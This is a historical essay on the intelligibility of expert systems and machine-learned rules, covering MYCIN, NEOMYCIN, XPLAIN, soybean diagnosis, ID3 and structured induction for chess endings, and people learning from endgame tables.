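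The computer scientist David Heckerman raised a deeper objection in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, which shows that the formula assumes pieces of evidence are independent in a strong sense that real problems seldom satisfy. If radio, television and a newspaper all report a disaster on the word of one source, the formula treats them as three independent reports. Rules that are perfectly clear individually can also give wrong results together. Suppose a system contains the rule "If the alarm sounds, there has been a burglary", and the radio then announces an earthquake that could have set off the alarm. The news makes it more likely that the alarm really sounded but less likely that there was a burglary. The rule can only pass the increase along, so it wrongly raises the certainty of a burglary.

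Edward Shortliffe, who had devised certainty factors with Bruce Buchanan, came to accept much of this. He and Heckerman wrote *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, which recommends diagrams, based on probability theory, that show how events depend on one another. The flaw seems to have done little harm in MYCIN itself. The program needed to pick out a group of the most likely causes of an infection, for which rough numbers were enough, and its builders found that experts needed no more than four or five grades of evidence.

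### MYCIN against the specialists

The group's third and most careful evaluation tested the program's prescriptions. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reports that a physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. The cases had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infections. Five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student read a written summary of each case and prescribed treatment. They had no time limit and could use any textbooks. MYCIN worked from the same summaries. The treatment the hospital had given was the tenth prescription for each case.

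Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on the management of meningitis, then judged the prescriptions. For each case, each specialist wrote their own prescription and rated the other ten as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable. The ten came in random order and a uniform format, and the specialists did not know that a computer had written any of them.

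| Prescriber | Ratings of "equivalent" or "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most judges, out of 10 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 (mean 55.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
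| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The figures support the conclusion that MYCIN prescribed about as well as the specialists did. It came first, but it beat the best of the faculty by only two ratings out of 80, and ten cases are very few, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. The hospital's own doctors equalled MYCIN on two of the three measures, partly by using more drugs. In eight cases they prescribed two or three drugs, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

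Experts on meningitis found more than two-fifths of the Stanford faculty's prescriptions unacceptable, so human experts had no single way of treating these patients. The judges saw only prescriptions, so a table of answers listing the same drugs would have earned the same score. The experiment is therefore evidence about acting on a machine's output.

MYCIN never entered clinical use. Its builders had planned to try it on the wards but never did, and they stopped developing its medical knowledge in 1978. *Major Lessons* gives several reasons, most of them practical. A consultation required typed answers to 50 or 60 questions, some about results already stored on other computers in the building. Doctors could not enter an important fact until the program prompted them for it. The computers that could run MYCIN were expensive, the program covered too few diseases, and the doctors at a teaching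 hospital did not particularly want its help. The project also lost its medical funding.

MYCIN's builders had surveyed doctors and concluded that they would not accept advice from a program that could not explain itself. MYCIN could explain itself up to a point, but hospitals still did not use it. This is poor evidence that its reasoning was unintelligible, because a perfectly clear program that required as much typing and cost as much would probably have gone unused too.

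### What GUIDON could not teach

William Clancey, who joined the project in 1975, built GUIDON, a program that discussed cases with medical students to teach them MYCIN's rules. The rules turned out not to be good enough to teach from, though the group had assumed that any knowledge good enough to solve the problems would be.

One of the rules reads, "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." Any doctor would agree with it, but it omits the reason, which is that the drug settles in a child's growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A student who has memorised the rule still needs the reason to know when to break it, for example when an infection may kill the child and stained teeth might be acceptable. Clancey recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) that he was already asking in an essay of April 1975 why such a simple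 rule was so difficult to understand.

The second gap concerned the order in which things happened. Rule 535, the one about alcoholism, has five conditions:

1. The infection is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

The order of the rule's five conditions mattered in MYCIN because the program checked them from first to last, although the order makes no logical difference. The first three set the context by making the program determine whether the patient had meningitis, and what kind, before it considered particular bacteria. The fourth stopped it from asking whether a small child was an alcoholic. Only the fifth was evidence about the organism. The experts who wrote the rule had a plan, but MYCIN stored all five conditions in the same way and had no record of that plan. It also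 had no record that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

Below that level, MYCIN had no plan. It tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. In one consultation the program asked about brain surgery, then crowded living conditions, alcohol, whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, two throat and ear diseases, removal of the spleen, and burns. Doctors tend to form a hypothesis early and choose questions that will test it. A student who read this transcript alongside every rule would still not have learned how to diagnose a patient.

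Rule 500 was close to an answer table. It divides the level of protein in the spinal fluid into five ranges and gives each range certainty factors for and against bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous infection. An expert explained the rule to Clancey much more briefly: a value under 40 suggested a virus, and one over 100 suggested one of the other three. This explanation rested on a still simpler idea, that infection of the membranes around the brain stimulates the production of protein. The program contained neither idea. Clancey doubted that a doctor new to MYCIN could safely change the figures without first learning why they were right, so leaving these ideas out was a problem for correcting the rules as well as for teaching them.

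People sometimes asked the group why it did not at least publish the rules for doctors and students to read. *Major Lessons* says this would not have been useful, because the rules "are not readable as text, nor were they intended to be."

Clancey thought that writing the missing steps as more rules would not work, because doctors cannot observe many of the steps. For example, an alcoholic may breathe in secretions that carry bacteria from the mouth to the lungs, and the bacteria then reach the brain through the blood. Doctors do not see this happen, and they usually infer it after they have made the diagnosis. A program that had to establish each step first would have made worse diagnoses. The added rules would also have no natural stopping point, since a full account of the tetracycline rule soon leads into the theory of chemical bonds.

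Clancey argued that an explanation satisfies a learner when it connects to something she already understands. He tried this with a program that restated the evidence in MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in a general story, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site of infection, multiplies and causes symptoms. The explanation need not be true. Medical students had long used the idea of "bacteria eating glucose" to remember that low sugar in the spinal fluid points to bacteria, and it still helped them even though biologists had discredited it.

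### NEOMYCIN: separating the facts from the strategy

Clancey's larger repair was a new program. Clancey and Letsinger's *NEOMYCIN* describes how they stored the different kinds of knowledge in MYCIN separately. One part classified diseases, so that bacterial meningitis was explicitly a kind of meningitis and meningitis a kind of infection. Another held causal links between diseases and symptoms. Everyday facts, such as the one that makes it pointless to ask about a child's drinking, had their own rules.

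The strategy became another set of rules, which named no diseases. One rule was, in effect, that if two diseases under consideration differ in how they develop or spread, the program should ask a question that tells them apart. To apply it, the program looked up the facts about the two diseases. For instance, a brain abscess affects one spot, so asking about signs of damage in one part of the brain would help distinguish it from a more widespread disease. A tutor could now state the principle once and show the student how it applied to each case. In MYCIN, 40 pairs of rules had relied on a single principle about weighing circumstantial evidence against laboratory evidence without stating it.

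NEOMYCIN also differed from MYCIN in reasoning from symptoms to possible diagnoses. A patient's stiff neck and headache could suggest meningitis to the program, as they might to a doctor. It then kept a short list of current hypotheses and used the list to choose its questions. MYCIN had never needed to form hypotheses this way, because a doctor who consulted it already suspected meningitis or a blood infection. Students have to learn how to reach that suspicion, so NEOMYCIN started from complaints such as headache and fever and covered some causes that were not infections.

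Clancey and Letsinger took the strategy from records of experts working through cases and from psychological research on diagnosis, and they called the result a psychological model. They knew MYCIN well, and they concluded that a teaching program should follow the structure of human reasoning as well as share its vocabulary. This supports the matching claim, but it is more a considered judgement by designers than a finding. In preliminary runs NEOMYCIN reached conclusions comparable to MYCIN's with fewer questions, but the paper reports no trial in which students learned more from it.

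MYCIN is a clear counterexample to the idea that rules are intelligible because they are rules. People wrote its rules by hand, in the right vocabulary, and students still could not learn diagnosis from them. NEOMYCIN was also made of rules that people had written, so the format neither caused the problem nor solved it.

### Reasons without a model of the doctor

William Swartout, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found the same problem in a program built differently from MYCIN. The Digitalis Therapy Advisor calculated doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous if the dose is slightly too high. In 1979 he let medical students and junior doctors use the program and ask questions aloud. One of them asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. The program could describe its steps but not justify them, and some of those steps were only record-keeping, such as adding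 an item to a list of reasons.

Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, compares this to baking. A cook can follow a recipe without knowing why it includes baking powder. Whoever wrote the recipe may have known, but the cake will rise whether or not the recipe explains why. Similarly, the programmer of the digitalis advisor used medical knowledge to write it, but the finished program worked without that knowledge.

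Swartout's answer, XPLAIN, was a system in which a second program wrote the advisor and kept a record of how it had done so. It began with two stores of knowledge:

- The *domain model* held medical facts. Low potassium, for example, makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to a fatal disturbance of the rhythm. Too much digitalis has the same effect.
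- The *domain principles* held general methods. One said that if some finding makes a drug's dangerous effect more likely, the program should check for the finding and reduce the dose if it is present.

The writing program started from the goal "administer digitalis" and broke it down into smaller goals. When it reached the goal of anticipating poisoning, it searched the medical facts for anything that fitted the principle, found low potassium and high calcium, and wrote a check for each. The finished advisor kept a record of these choices. If a doctor asked why it needed the potassium level, the advisor could now explain that low potassium and digitalis promote the same dangerous change, and that it would therefore lower the dose. Its explanations could also leave out record-keeping steps, since the principles marked which steps mattered medically.

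XPLAIN differs from the friendly front end that Michie and Johnston dismissed, because its explanations and its program came from the same facts and principles. Swartout considered storing ready-made sentences beside each piece of code but rejected the idea, partly because someone could change the code and forget to update the sentences. His trial with medical students used the old advisor, however, so it shows what users wanted to know, but not whether XPLAIN's answers satisfied them.

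XPLAIN is evidence against taking NEOMYCIN as proof that a machine must reason like a doctor. Its explanations draw on facts about hearts and drugs and a record of how a program used those facts, without describing how a cardiologist thinks. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, who designed MYCIN's explanations, took a similar view in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, where they wrote that a rule-based consultation system "need not be a psychological model". Clancey later described the justifications of rules as "post-hoc design rationales", which help people interpret and improve a rule but don't prove it correct.

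Clancey's experience with doctors strengthens the reply. When he asked them to justify rules that they believed and followed, very often they could not, or they answered so slowly and tentatively that they were evidently not reporting steps they had taken. Experts leave out the intermediate steps because these seldom change from one patient to the next. A faithful copy of a doctor's thinking, like a copy of Berliner's store of chess patterns, might therefore have contained the tetracycline rule but nothing about bones or teeth. To justify the rule, a machine needs knowledge that the expert no longer uses and may never have learned.

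The reply works less well for strategy. A student must eventually diagnose patients without the program, so she needs a procedure she can carry out in her head, and she could not do that with MYCIN's exhaustive search through its rules. NEOMYCIN met this need with the procedure doctors use. But the human window rests on the same requirement, and a procedure no doctor had ever used could also meet it, if it was short enough to follow and the student could see why it worked.

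## Soybean disease and pawn endings: rules learned from examples

MYCIN's builders got their rules by asking specialists, as did most people who built expert systems in the 1970s. A programmer, or *knowledge engineer*, interviewed the expert, turned her answers into rules and pointed out contradictions. *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* (Shapiro, 1983), a doctoral thesis supervised in Michie's circle at Edinburgh, reports that one working rule a day counted as adequate progress. It also cites an estimate that a grandmaster knows some 50,000 chess patterns. If each pattern needed one rule, writing them at that pace would take two centuries of working days. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, had already called acquiring such knowledge the field's "bottleneck problem" in 1977.

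### What experts cannot put into words

Part of the trouble is that experts are not hired to explain how they work. Shapiro gives the example of a mass spectroscopist whom a chemical company hires to interpret spectra. The spectroscopist learned to do this largely from experience, has forgotten much of how he learned it, and has no special skill at describing it.

This would make rule-writing slow but not impossible. Michie found that the more complex a skill is, the less of it experts can state. He took the rest to be intuitive and hidden even from the expert, which suggests a harder limit. He also observed that experts who train apprentices state few rules and teach mostly through a graded series of examples.

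Shapiro found some support for this in chess books. A good manual on the ending of king and pawn against king gives a few principles and about a dozen examples, which are enough for a human reader but not for a programmer. For a harder ending, in which a pawn one step from promotion faces a rook, none of the five books he consulted gave any treatment at all. (Their authors may simply have thought that readers would seldom meet it.)

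In *Mind over Machine* (1986), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, made the stronger claim that only beginners follow rules. Experts, they argued, see a situation as like others they have met and respond as they did before. They thought that an expert who must state her rules goes back to the ones she learned as a beginner and no longer uses. As evidence, the brothers had Julio Kaplan, an International Master, play chess at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master.

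Kaplan's games suggest that a master can play well without conscious reasoning, but his play may still depend on unconscious rule-like processes. Michie believed in roughly this kind of process. In *Cognitive emulation in expert system design*, Slatter doubted that argument alone could settle whether programs can model expert thought, and pointed to psychological research suggesting that people hold some kinds of knowledge in a rule-like form.

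The two views weaken the rules claim in different ways. If Michie is right, people cannot write the rules for a complex skill by hand, but a program might recover them from an expert's decisions, and she might then recognise them as hers. On the Dreyfuses' view, the expert has no such rules to recover, so rules learned from her decisions, or even written by her, could reproduce those decisions without resembling the way she makes them. Their view also strengthens the earlier doubt about the strictest form of the matching claim, which was that an exact copy of a master's store of patterns might be unable to explain its moves.

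### Soybeans in Illinois

In 1980 Ryszard Michalski and R. L. Chilausky, at the University of Illinois, published a comparison of written and learned rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. Barry Jacobsen, a plant pathologist who specialised in these diseases, worked with the programmers to write one set of rules. A learning program derived the other set from past cases, each consisting of 35 observations (such as the month, the rainfall and the state of the leaves) and a confirmed diagnosis.

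The program learned rules for one disease at a time. It picked a case of the disease and looked for general conditions that fitted this case but no case of any other disease. Then it picked a case that these conditions had missed, and repeated the process until it had covered every case of the disease. Witten and Frank's textbook *Data Mining* gives a rule learned from the soybean data. The rule diagnoses Rhizoctonia root rot if the leaves are normal, the stem is abnormal, the stem has cankers below the soil line, and the cankers are brown. A pathologist could check all four conditions in the field.

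Michie gives accuracy figures from an earlier report of the project, Michalski, Chilausky and Jacobsen (1976), *An Application of Variable-Valued Logic to Inductive Learning*. The project used 307 cases for training and 376 new ones for testing, covering 19 diseases. Jacobsen's rules diagnosed 83 percent of the new cases correctly, while the learned rules got all but one right. Jacobsen worked hard to improve his rules and reached 93 percent, and then adopted the machine's rules as his own reference material.

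Writers usually cite the 1980 paper for a wider gap, 97.6 percent against 71.8. The data may explain some of the discrepancy, since *Soybean Disease Diagnosis* (1992), a researcher's note, discusses differences between the 1980 paper and two circulating versions of the data.

On either set of figures, the learned rules were clearly better than the written ones. The study does not show whether they were better than Jacobsen himself, because it compared only the two sets of rules and did not test how many of the plants he could diagnose correctly by looking at them. If he would have got nearly all of them right, the 83 percent scored by his rules measures how much of his skill he could put into words, which would support Michie. The task was also fairly simple, as Slatter notes, and people had chosen the 35 observations, so the program did not have to work out what to look at. Slatter points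 out that learned rules usually still reflect an expert's view of the subject, since an expert has selected the concepts and the examples.

In *A Theory and Methodology of Inductive Learning* (1983), Michalski required a learning program to produce symbolic descriptions "semantically and structurally similar to those a human expert might produce" from the same cases, as well as being accurate. Each part of a description should be understandable as a single chunk of information and translate directly into ordinary language.

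This makes the matching claim a requirement for learning programs, and it does not depend on the rules claim. The description has to look as if an expert could have written it. It does not have to be written by an expert or describe how any expert actually thinks, so the requirement could survive even if the Dreyfuses were right. It is less clear how well the soybean rules met it. Shapiro writes that plant pathologists could understand the rules and check them mentally, but he also calls their transparency "reasonable, although not ideal".

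### How ID3 grows a tree

While teaching at Stanford in 1978, Michie set his class a problem from the chess ending of king and rook against king and knight. The program had to recognise positions in which the side with the knight was about to lose it or be checkmated. His laboratory thought this too complex to program by conventional means. Ross Quinlan, a visiting professor from Sydney, tried the exercise by extending a learning program that the psychologist Earl Hunt had developed in the 1960s. The result was ID3, which builds decision trees from examples whose correct class it already has:

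1. Take a random sample of the examples as a working set.
2. Find the feature that best separates the classes in the working set, and divide the set according to that feature.
3. Do the same within each group, until every group contains only one class. The divisions form a tree.
4. Try the tree on the remaining examples. If it gets any wrong, add some of them to the working set, throw the tree away and go back to step 2.

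In a hard case, the program might go round this loop 19 or 20 times.

To find the best feature, ID3 uses *entropy*, a measure of how mixed a group is. If a fraction *p* of the group belongs to one class and a fraction *q* to the other, then

H = −*p* log₂ *p* − *q* log₂ *q*

H is 0 when all the examples belong to one class (taking 0 × log₂ 0 as 0) and 1 when they divide equally. The *information gain* of a feature is the entropy of the group before the split minus the average entropy of the smaller groups after it, weighted by size. ID3 splits on the feature with the largest gain.

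Shapiro illustrates the program with the decision whether to use an umbrella. The weather is wet, dry or blustery, you are sheltered or not, and you are already soaked or not, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 situations. An umbrella is worth using in only one of them, when it is wet and you are neither sheltered nor soaked. With one situation in one class and eleven in the other, the entropy is

H = −(1/12) log₂ (1/12) − (11/12) log₂ (11/12) ≈ 0.414

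Splitting by weather gives three groups of four. The dry and blustery groups have an entropy of 0, because nobody in them should use an umbrella. The wet group has one "use" and three "don't use", so its entropy is 0.811. The weighted average is (4/12) × 0.811 ≈ 0.270, and the gain is 0.414 − 0.270 ≈ 0.143. Splitting by shelter instead gives two groups of six, with entropies of 0 and 0.650. Their average is 0.325, and the gain is 0.089. Splitting by being soaked gives the same gain.

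So the tree starts with the weather. Among the four wet situations, shelter and soaking tie, and Shapiro's version of the program picks shelter because it comes first in the list of features. The finished tree therefore tests the weather, then shelter, then whether you are soaked. Most people would probably ask the questions in much the same order, but this is a coincidence. The calculation depends only on how the examples divide, and takes no account of whether a person would think to ask a question at that point or could see why it mattered.

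### A tree that baffled a chess master

Quinlan then tried a harder version of the rook and knight problem, which looks one half-move further ahead. Chess masters can take half a minute to judge such a position and occasionally get it wrong. Quinlan worked out 49 features that a program could use, and ID3 then grew a tree of 84 tests from 715 examples in 34 seconds. The best program he could write by hand took him months and ran at a fifth of the tree's speed.

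The tree was accurate, but a chess master who saw it could not make sense of any part of it, which Michie calls "a total blackout". His laboratory repeatedly saw the same problem with other chess endings, and industrial partners saw it in circuit-board fault-finding and process control. Michie worried about cheap, automatic production of code that nobody could follow, when handwritten programs for critical systems were already too opaque to be safe.

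### Shapiro's structured induction

Shapiro's remedy was to make ID3 solve many small problems instead of one large one. He called the method *structured induction*, and it works like this:

1. The expert breaks the problem into sub-problems, and breaks these down further until each question is simple enough for a programmer to write a short routine that answers it.
2. Starting at the bottom, the expert supplies example positions for one sub-problem, with the right answers, and ID3 grows a tree from them.
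3. The expert reads the tree and tries it on new positions. If it gets one wrong, she adds that position to the examples, or the programmer corrects a faulty feature, and ID3 grows the tree again.
4. The sub-problem gets a name, and its tree then serves as a single test in the tree one level up.

He tried this on two chess endings. In the easier one, White has a king and a pawn, Black has only a king, and it is Black's move. The program must decide whether White can win. In the harder one, Black also has a rook, it is White's move, and White's pawn is on a7, one step from becoming a queen.

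The top tree for the rook ending is short enough to give in full. If White can safely capture the rook, White wins. Otherwise White wins unless Black can delay the promotion, a black piece controls the promotion square, White is in stalemate, or Black threatens a delayed skewer. A *skewer* is an attack on a piece that has to move and so exposes another piece behind it. "Black can delay the promotion" is itself the name of a tree, which tests for five kinds of delay. Four of these have their own trees.

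The program could also explain a verdict by printing the questions it had tested and their answers. In one position the white king is on g8, the black king on c7 and Black's rook on d4. If the pawn promotes on a8, the rook can give check from d8, where it stands between the white king and the new queen and is protected by the black king, so White loses the queen. The shortest explanation the program gave was that Black's king controls the key square, which creates a threat of double attack, and that this threat delays the promotion, so the position is not won. Shapiro showed three forms of the explanation to Danny Kopec, a US National Master and former Scottish champion, who clearly preferred the shortest.

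To see what the hierarchy contributed, Shapiro also gave ID3 the bottom-level features for each ending without any sub-problems, and ID3 grew a single large tree per ending. Changing the program's settings produced many such trees. All the trees in the table below, structured or not, classify every legal position correctly. A *node* is either a test or an answer.

| | King and pawn against king | King and pawn on a7 against king and rook |
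|---|---|---|
| Legal positions | 83,622 | 209,718 |
| **With sub-problems** | | |
| Number of trees | 6 | 9 |
| Nodes in all the trees together | 83 | 108 |
| Most tests in any one tree | 10 | 7 |
| Examples needed | 60 | 61 |
| **Without sub-problems** | | |
| Nodes in the single tree | 79 (among the smallest of 128) | 82 (the smallest of 50; the average was 95.6) |
| Examples needed | 304 | 175 |

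The structured versions are at least as large as the single trees. For the rook ending, the nine structured trees together have more nodes than the average single tree and take slightly more computing to run. Both kinds use the same features but arrange them differently. Each structured tree is a straight line of questions, with an answer branching off at each step, and in the rook ending none has more than seven questions. The smallest single tree for that ending has a path of fourteen tests in a row, and tests for the same thing appear in separate branches. It also has no part that corresponds to "Black can delay the promotion", just as the zoo's decision tree has none that corresponds to "carnivore".

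This matters for Michie's human window. A reader of the structured version can take one short tree at a time and treat the other trees it names as settled, so she has little to keep in mind at once even though the whole is not small. Counting the nodes would not have shown which version a person could follow.

Shapiro's evidence that people could follow it is thin. He himself rated the structured trees for the rook ending "excellent" and the single trees "poor", and Kopec was comparing forms of explanation, not kinds of tree. Michie later tested whether people also perform better after studying machine-made knowledge.

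There is better evidence that the structure helped people to correct the program. Shapiro's group built the rook version before they had a table of correct answers for the ending. When the table was ready, they found that the program was wrong about only 15 of the 209,718 positions. Using the printed explanations, they corrected these in two hours, whereas errors of similar subtlety had earlier taken them about twenty times as long. But they had built the program themselves, and someone unfamiliar with it might have been slower.

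Even the structured trees sometimes gave the right answer for a reason no chess player would give. The experts had supplied a test for whether White was already checkmated, but ID3 left it out because other tests happened to cover all those positions. The program therefore attributed one checkmate to a delay caused by White's king standing in the pawn's way. Shapiro suggested letting experts require that certain tests appear in the tree, or appear in a certain order.

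### Opacity without learning, and structure from people

Shapiro's readable trees came from the same learning algorithm as the tree that baffled the chess master, and people have also written opaque programs without it, so learning alone does not explain the opacity. In 1977 D. Beal wrote 48 rules for the ending of king and pawn against king. They were correct and very fast but, according to Shapiro, completely opaque to anyone who inspected them. Niblett (1982), in *Validation of Machine-Oriented Strategies in Chess Endgames*, used the accumulated knowledge of chess masters to program the defence with a knight against a rook. He concluded that trying to make such a strategy fully correct led to a system that was hard to modify and "conceptually opaque". He had more success with king and pawn against king, for which he built a hierarchical strategy that Shapiro used as the basis for his own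 sub-problems.

Much of the knowledge was also in the hierarchy. Shapiro gave ID3 the same 61 examples that had been enough for a perfect structured version of the rook ending, but without the sub-problems. The resulting trees classified about 72 percent of positions correctly on average, compared with about 62 percent for always answering "won". The initial uncertainty about whether a position is won is 0.959 bits, and these trees removed only 0.151 bits. Shapiro attributed the removal of the remaining 84 percent of the uncertainty to the hierarchy, though he acknowledged that ID3 might perform worse when it has many features to choose from.

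People also wrote the routines at the bottom level, such as the one that tests whether White can capture the rook safely. These routines contain chess knowledge and average about fifteen lines each, and the trees don't show how they work. In the easier ending, the group kept altering the routines to remove individual errors, and Shapiro admits that they became "cumbersome and internally opaque".

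None of this quite shows that the machine had to represent the ending as experts do. The masters Shapiro consulted thought nobody could ever write a complete and understandable account of the rook ending. He and two graduate students, none of them a strong player, made the first version of the hierarchy. Shapiro had known nothing about the ending when he started, yet this version was already correct for 99 percent of positions. Kopec joined later, supplied examples that exposed its errors, and preferred to put the delayed skewer at the top level. People could follow the resulting division of the problem and a master accepted it, but nobody had copied it from the way a master thought about the ending.

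Structured induction soon spread beyond chess. Michie describes two programs, WILLARD and EARL. WILLARD forecasts severe thunderstorms with thirty small rules learned from about 140 examples. EARL, which diagnoses faults in electrical transformers, agreed with the expert behind it in all 30 test cases, and an insurance company used it. But each new task needs a new hierarchy. When Robert Reinke, a student, adapted Shapiro's hierarchy to endings with the pawn on the next file, his program was correct on 94.8 percent of positions, and the delayed skewer appeared in three separate places in the hierarchy.

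In *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (1988), Michie and Hayes-Michie still described inventing sub-concepts as the human expert's job in all expert systems. They hoped to automate this with programs such as their colleague Stephen Muggleton's DUCE, which looks for combinations of features that recur across examples and proposes them as new concepts. Muggleton had tried DUCE on Shapiro's rook ending, and Ivan Bratko, a computer scientist and chess expert, found the proposed concepts meaningful. However, a person still had to review each proposal and either reject it or name it.

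## Two bishops against a knight: can people learn from machine-made knowledge?

Walter Browne learned to win queen against rook by playing against an answer table that gave no explanations, but he started from what masters already knew about that ending. King and two bishops against king and knight is a harder test of whether people can learn from machine-made knowledge, because masters were wrong about this ending.

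### Roycroft against the table

Chess writers had assumed that the side with the knight could normally draw. John Roycroft, an endgame specialist who edited the magazine *EG*, suggested that Ken Thompson compute the complete table. Thompson did, and they published the result in 1983. The side with the bishops can win from all but a few elementary or bizarre positions. Roycroft then set out to learn how to win them.

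He was a promising pupil. Although he was not of master strength, he had played every move perfectly when Danny Kopec and Tim Niblett tested him on rook against knight, another ending that nobody fully understood until a computer solved it. His own account of the new project, *Expert Against Oracle*, accompanies the 1988 report by Michie and Hayes-Michie. In the first part of the project, which began in October 1984, he could prepare with any aid except the table itself, though he was allowed twelve lines of play already extracted from it. He then played against the table, which always makes the best move.

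In the second part Roycroft could consult the table freely. For any position it gave him only the best moves and the number of moves left. Michie and Hayes-Michie concluded that he could not master the whole ending but had achieved "at least partial mastery". Guid (2010) gives a less favourable account in *Search and Knowledge for Human and Machine Problem Solving*, a doctoral thesis from Ljubljana, writing that after a year's effort Roycroft still could not beat the table from many of the winning positions.

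Roycroft also described one of the longest wins as five phases, and his description makes it fairly clear where his understanding gave out:

1. White frees a trapped king or bishop, which may take a dozen moves.
2. White slowly forces Black out of the centre. Black retreats to a defensive formation known since 1851, with the knight next to a corner square and the king beside it. This takes about 14 moves.
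3. White reaches one of only four known positions that drive the black king out of this formation for good, in about 8 moves.
4. For more than 20 moves, Black keeps trying and failing to rebuild the formation, and ends up at the edge of the board.
5. White wins the knight in the last dozen moves or so.

Phases 1, 2, 3 and 5 each have an aim that a player could pursue. Phase 4 takes up about a third of the win, and Roycroft could say only that it was complex, fluid and in no textbook, with moments of "excruciating slowness and mystery". The table contains the right move for every position in Phase 4, but Roycroft had no idea that explained how the moves fit together.

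This was one man's performance, with nobody to compare him to. It shows that an expert can make some progress with an unexplained table, but not how much further this man would have got if someone had been able to explain phase 4 to him.

### Thirteen masters and a queen

Michie's group next chose queen against two bishops, an ending with some hundred million positions that they thought even less accessible to people. Roycroft wrote to thirteen chess masters and analysts, enclosing a win of the maximum length, 71 moves, from Thompson's table. He asked them to identify the main features of the play, which might or might not be phases, and included his own five phases for the earlier ending as a guide. Michie and Hayes-Michie call all thirteen grandmasters, though only four have that title in their list. Three replied, and all asked to remain anonymous.

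The first saw "no special phases". He noticed that the queen often moved suddenly to a distant square, and that White took care to avoid one formation that leads to a draw. The second divided the game at moves 5, 24 and 60. The third divided it at moves 10 and 43, and compared the queen to a dog driving sheep into a pen.

These experts did not share a representation of the ending that a machine could have copied. The second master doubted that the phases he had identified were real. He wrote that in translating the play for humans "we 'invent' phases and short manoeuvres, but are they really there?" He recognised every manoeuvre he had noted, but could find no pattern that would help a player choose them in the right order, and suspected that there was none. He thought the most useful thing players had learned from the computer was that the ending could be won, since they would now keep trying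 where they might have agreed a draw.

Three replies about a single game are not much evidence, but the doubt is serious for Michie's programme because it suggests that some correct knowledge may have no short description in any vocabulary. The master's own practical answer was that teachers would devise patterns, "real or imaginary", in enough detail for a player to win.

Michie and his colleagues hoped that a program could find the patterns instead. Stephen Muggleton's CIGOL, a successor to DUCE, was meant to invent concepts from raw positions. In a demonstration, a user entered two positions with a white rook and two kings, both illegal because the kings stood diagonally next to each other, on c4 and d5 in one and on c5 and d6 in the other. CIGOL first generalized that any position with the kings on those two files was illegal, and the user rejected this. It then generated a new relation,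 holding between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6, and prompted the user to name it. The user typed "adjacent". This was a long way from explaining phase 4, because people already had the concept, the ending had only three pieces, and a person had to reject the program's mistakes.

### A textbook made with a table

Guid and his colleagues in Ljubljana had more success, with an easier ending and a larger role for a human expert. A king, bishop and knight can force checkmate against a lone king, but only in a corner of the colour the bishop moves on. Textbooks divide the win into driving the king to the edge, forcing it into a corner of that colour and giving mate. Knowing these stages is hardly enough to win. In 2001 the grandmaster Vladimir Epishin failed to force his opponent's king into the correct corner, and the game was drawn.

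The method paired a chess expert of FIDE master rank, a title below grandmaster, with a learning program that had access to the table. In one exchange, the program had learned the goal of pushing the black king towards the edge, but found a position in which achieving it made the win longer. It displayed the position and prompted the expert for a better goal. He suggested building a barrier and squeezing the king into the corner. To express this, the group added a feature called "king area", which measures how much room the king has. The program then searched for positions in which carrying out the new goal made the win longer, picked the one furthest from mate, and prompted him to say whether he would admonish a student for playing that way. The move left mate ten moves away when a better one left it eight. He said he would not, so the rule stayed.

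Repeated exchanges of this kind produced ten goals in order of priority, with a default. A student always pursues the highest goal she can achieve, looking no more than three moves ahead. At the start, the expert could not have written instructions this precise, and he was unaware of some of the concepts that ended up in them.

This is close to what *A Model for Intelligible Interaction* calls *two-way intelligibility*, which roughly means that the person and the machine can each use what the other provides to confirm or revise their own account. The expert's barrier changed the program's rules, and the program's counterexamples made him reconsider his advice. During Roycroft's year with the table, information passed only from the table to him.

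The program gets more detailed rules than the student does. One of the student's goals is "Block the way to the wrong corner." The program's version of this goal also requires the black king to stay on the edge, the white knight to stay off it, and the white king to keep its central position. Guid leaves these conditions out of the student's instructions because a person can be expected to see, at least eventually, that breaking them does not help.

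Guid tested the result in three ways:

- Three chess teachers, including the selectors of two Slovenian national squads, read the instructions and judged them suitable for teaching.
- A program followed the rules from 100 positions, each at least 28 moves from mate, against perfect defence. It won every time, in 32 moves on average when it carried out each goal as quickly as possible and 38 when it did so as slowly as possible. Chess rules allow 50.
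- Four grandmasters watched 30 games in a simpler ending, king and rook against king, and rated from 1 to 10 how human the play looked. Play by rules made with the same method averaged 4.1, 7.1, 8.2 and 7.3 from the four judges, and perfect play from the table averaged 2.2, 3.1, 1.8 and 2.0.

So the rules are correct, and grandmasters find this style of play much more natural than the table's. But Guid reports no trial in which anyone studied the instructions and then tried to give mate. The teachers who approved the instructions were predicting that students would succeed. Guid also started from an ending that people knew how to win, and left two bishops against a knight for future work.

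### Weak, strong and ultra-strong

Michie proposed his scale of weak, strong and ultra-strong machine learning in 1988 to replace such predictions with measurements. According to *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, machine learning is ultra-strong only if users who study a program's symbolic output perform better than users who study only the training data.

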